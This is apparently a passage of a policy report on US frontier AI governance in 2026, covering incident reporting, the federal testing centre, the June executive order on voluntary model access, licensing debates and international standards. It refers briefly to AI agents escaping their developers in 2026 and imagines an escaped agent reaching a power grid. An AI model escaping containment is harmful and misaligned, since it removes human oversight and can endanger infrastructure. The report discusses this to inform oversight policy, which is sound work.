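House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to report incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, in addition to the 15-day deadline in California and the 72-hour deadline in New York, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. A developer whose agent escaped could therefore have to report the same event three times, each with a different deadline.

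LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning models set up for some use, although developers of models with systemic risk must report incidents too. If someone stole the weights of the chemists' model, no product would have malfunctioned, and the developer might argue that it had nothing to report.

A common format would let developers send the same report to every authority. The first notice, due within 48 hours, could give just the model, what happened, whether it is still happening, who may be affected, whether the weights may have left the developer's control, and whom to call. A fuller report after 15 days could explain the cause. Each report would also carry a severity level, so that officials could distinguish an order for a restricted chemical that was blocked from one that was delivered. Near-misses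 should go in the same system at the lowest level, because a dozen developers will have too few serious incidents for anyone to learn much from those alone.

Voluntary reports in this format would show which entries people misunderstand before a law makes the reports compulsory. The US government has an opportunity to propose such a format. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump announced on 4 October, is reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. It has 120 days, so its report is due around 1 February 2027.

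### The American centre

The Biden administration founded the centre as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that it would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). After an executive order of 29 September 2026 required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in documents other than statutes, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order kept the existing legal definition of AI for the time being, so the new name gave the centre no new powers.

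NIST describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, a task in some tension with neutral measurement.

By May 2026 the centre had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had also carried out at least 40 evaluations. These are useful practice for a future regulator, but the number doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was or whether a developer changed anything afterwards.

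The centre's position then weakened. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House had already removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about the latest agreements, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The ban may not have covered foreign models, because NIST still lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out in the middle of that month.

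### The June order on voluntary access

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of models. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting others, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

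Developers may ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

The order has gaps as the basis for a frontier regime. It covers only hacking, so the chemists' model could greatly help a poisoner and still fall outside it. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't work out in advance whether its model qualifies, as it can with a compute threshold. The order also puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge. They consult NIST, among other bodies, but the order doesn't mention NIST's centre.

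A draft had allowed 90 days for the review. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could do the review alongside their other preparations, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He expected the framework to apply to large jumps in hacking ability, not to routine new versions.

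Outsiders could not check that reading. The administration finished the framework in August but had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

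### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The government described access as voluntary but also acted against particular models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Export controls restrict the transfer of a technology to people abroad or to foreign nationals. Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception*, a self-published essay and so a weaker source, says that Anthropic could not realistically check each user's nationality and switched the models off worldwide.

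If that account is right, the tool was far broader than the danger required. An authority with graded powers could have ordered identity checks for the hacking functions without restricting anyone else's access.

The centre had little say in the decision. Transformer reports that the centre's head, Chris Fall, was briefed on what the Anthropic model could do, and that his office seems to have tested it days before the shutdown. The decision came out of a contest for influence among Sacks, the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, the Commerce secretary. None of them had a legal duty to consider the test results. Part of Transformer's account rests on unnamed sources.

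Conner calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as voluntary "in name only". The June order gives no official the right to refuse a release, but a company that has seen a competitor's models go offline has a strong reason to cooperate. It also has no published criteria to meet and no obvious way to appeal.

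### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money. Transformer gives figures for both.

| | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | About $15 million in 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan | Almost six times as much, which would be nearly $90 million |
| Staff | Small but technically strong | More than three times as many |
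| Power to compel developers | None | None |
| Links to government | On the edge of the decisions about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 | Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI |
| Flaws credited to it in developers' reports on those models | None | Several |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because developers decide what to put in these reports, and anything the American centre found in classified tests would probably be missing. Still, the British institute has become influential without regulatory powers, which suggests that money, staff and access to ministers matter a lot. But its access to models depends on companies' consent, which a developer with something to hide could withdraw.

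Congress has considered strengthening the American centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's existing tasks into law, raise its budget to $20 million and order a study on moving it out of NIST. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and have the centre license the private firms that audit models. Some lawmakers would prefer to put the centre in another department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote growth and may not welcome a finding that delays a profitable model. One option is the Department of Energy, which already has national security resources and a computing agreement with AI companies.

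A statute would give the centre's staff some protection against the next change of policy. It would protect their results only if it also required officials to consider those results before acting on a model and to publish a summary afterwards.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) counts 55 Senate seats and 256 House seats for them, with a few races still open. On those figures, they would need five more Senate votes to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 12 more votes in the Senate and 34 more in the House. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that the June order remains in force because the election doesn't undo executive action.

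Bills that the outgoing Congress hasn't passed lapse in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties and would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants NIST to set enforceable standards and wants models to be audited before release. A federal law that overrides state laws has become much less likely.

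Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected Congress to pass a law within a few months requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, partly because the defeat might change the president's mind. According to the National Law Review, comprehensive legislation may have to wait until after 2028 unless there is a major incident. Hashim was writing the morning after the vote, and his forecast depends on the support of several Republican senators and Trump's signature. Hearings and a larger budget for the centre look more attainable in 2027, and both would be useful preparation for any later law.

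### The argument for licensing

Under licensing, a developer needs a public authority's permission before it trains or releases a model. The main argument for licensing is that some harms can't be reversed. If the developer of the chemists' model publishes its weights and the model later proves to help novices a great deal, a fine can't undo the release. The developer also knows more about the model than anyone else and earns money by releasing it, so supporters of licensing want it to prove its case first.

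Licensing would also stop rivals from gaining an advantage when one company is careful. In September, OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its strongest models to improve its safeguards. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company now cites the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Under a licensing law, its competitors would have faced the same conditions.

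Requiring permission to train a model addresses different dangers from requiring permission to release it. Before training, the authority can only guess at the model's abilities, but it can inspect the developer's security and its plans for containing agents. Such an inspection would have been worth doing before the escapes of 2026. Before release, the authority has test results, but someone may already have stolen the weights.

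In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Applied to licensing, this would mean approving a company's security and incident plans once a year instead of approving each model. Releases would be faster, but the authority might miss a dangerous ability in one model from a well-run company.

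### Objections and replies

Licensing favours large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If an application costs $3 million in tests and staff time, it adds 0.3 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 30 per cent to that of a $10 million one. The two-step screen and free public testing described in the previous section would remove most of this cost. They would do less to reduce delays, which a large company can survive but a start-up with six months of cash can't.

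Waiting also hurts everyone else, since a model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who repair them. Four teams that each spend 30 days on a model can review 48 a year, but only 16 if each review takes 90 days. The tighter version of the screen sent about 59 models a year to testing, more than these teams could license. They could probably handle the ones that failed the tests or gave unclear results. A statute could exempt minor updates and set a deadline for each decision, but it would have to specify what happens when the deadline passes. Automatic approval would reward developers for submitting confusing evidence, and automatic refusal would let an understaffed office block a harmless model.

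The objection about measurement is harder to answer. Suppose nine of those 59 models are dangerous, and the authority's tests detect 80 per cent of dangerous models but fail 10 per cent of harmless ones. The authority would refuse about seven dangerous models and five harmless ones, and license two dangerous ones. Customers might then trust those two more than they would without a licence.

Supporters can answer that without a licence, someone who works for the developer still makes the decision, using the same poor tests. They can also make the licence temporary and limit it, for instance to customers who have passed an identity check. These are good arguments against regulators doing nothing, but they make a much stronger case for a narrow licence than for an official verdict that a model is safe. A narrow licence would be based on things an official can verify, such as secure weights and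 filters that run on all traffic.

American critics also fear favouritism. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and the company sued. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute warns that a government role in early access could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. A licensing power could be misused in the same way. However, the government had enough power to stop Mythos and Fable without a licensing law, and a statute could at least require published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal. Those features would also help a licensing law survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to approve speech in advance.

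### Powers that start on a condition

A legislature can write strict powers into law now and delay their start until a stated condition is met. In a simple version of this, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would reverse the order by pausing advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

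An emergency power deals with one model at a time, but the same technique could hold a whole licensing regime in reserve. For example, the law could require developers to get permission to release models with chemical abilities once two independent evaluators have found that a model at least doubles a novice's success, or have been unable to rule this out. Until then, developers would only have to register, report and test.

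This answers part of the objection about measurement, because nobody has to run a licensing system before there is evidence of a need. It also gives developers notice of what would bring the system into force. That condition is difficult to set. If it requires proof of harm, the system may start too late for weights that anyone can download. If inconclusive tests are enough, today's models may already meet it, since several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out such help. A legislature should test the condition on existing models before voting, to find out whether the system would take effect immediately or be held in reserve.

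Someone also has to declare that the condition is met. A secretary who answers to the president may delay the declaration for a favoured company or hurry it for a disfavoured one. It would be safer for the technical centre to publish its finding and for the secretary then to have 14 days to act or explain in writing why not. The register, the evaluators and their facilities must exist before the condition is met for this to work, so the same law should fund them from the start.

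### Agreeing across borders

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that the United States lead work on international technical standards for frontier models, above all for AI systems that help develop their successors. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, these could include common measurements, rules for human oversight of automated research, and shared severity levels and reporting thresholds for incidents. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) adds that each government would decide whether and how to put the standards into law. OpenAI says the framework isn't meant as a system of licensing or compulsory review before release.

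That exclusion suits OpenAI, which would be among the first to need a licence. It also makes agreement easier, because countries can use the same measurement even when their policies differ. German and Japanese evaluators could run the same uplift test on the chemists' model and accept each other's results, even if Germany required safeguards and Japan only published advice. The developer would do one set of tests instead of two, and a second institute could repeat a sample of them.

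OpenAI would build on the existing safety institutes and their international network, which wrote the July guidance on automated tests. It lists bodies in ten countries, from the UK and Japan to Kenya and India. Germany's is very new; LawAI reports that the country's National Security Council decided to set it up on 8 June 2026. Expertise is therefore uneven, and the better-equipped institutes would have to train the others. Two American policies could hinder this cooperation. CAISI's mandate includes ensuring US "dominance" of international standards, which may discourage partners. And if the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models abroad, the British institute could lose early access to the models it tests best.

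China isn't on OpenAI's list. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that in September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Such a channel can work even if the two governments distrust each other on most other subjects, as long as they define an incident the same way. If an agent escaped from a company in one country and reached a power grid in the other, officials would need to know within hours which model it was, whether it was still running and who could stop it. The short first notice described earlier would contain those facts without requiring either government to reveal how the model works.
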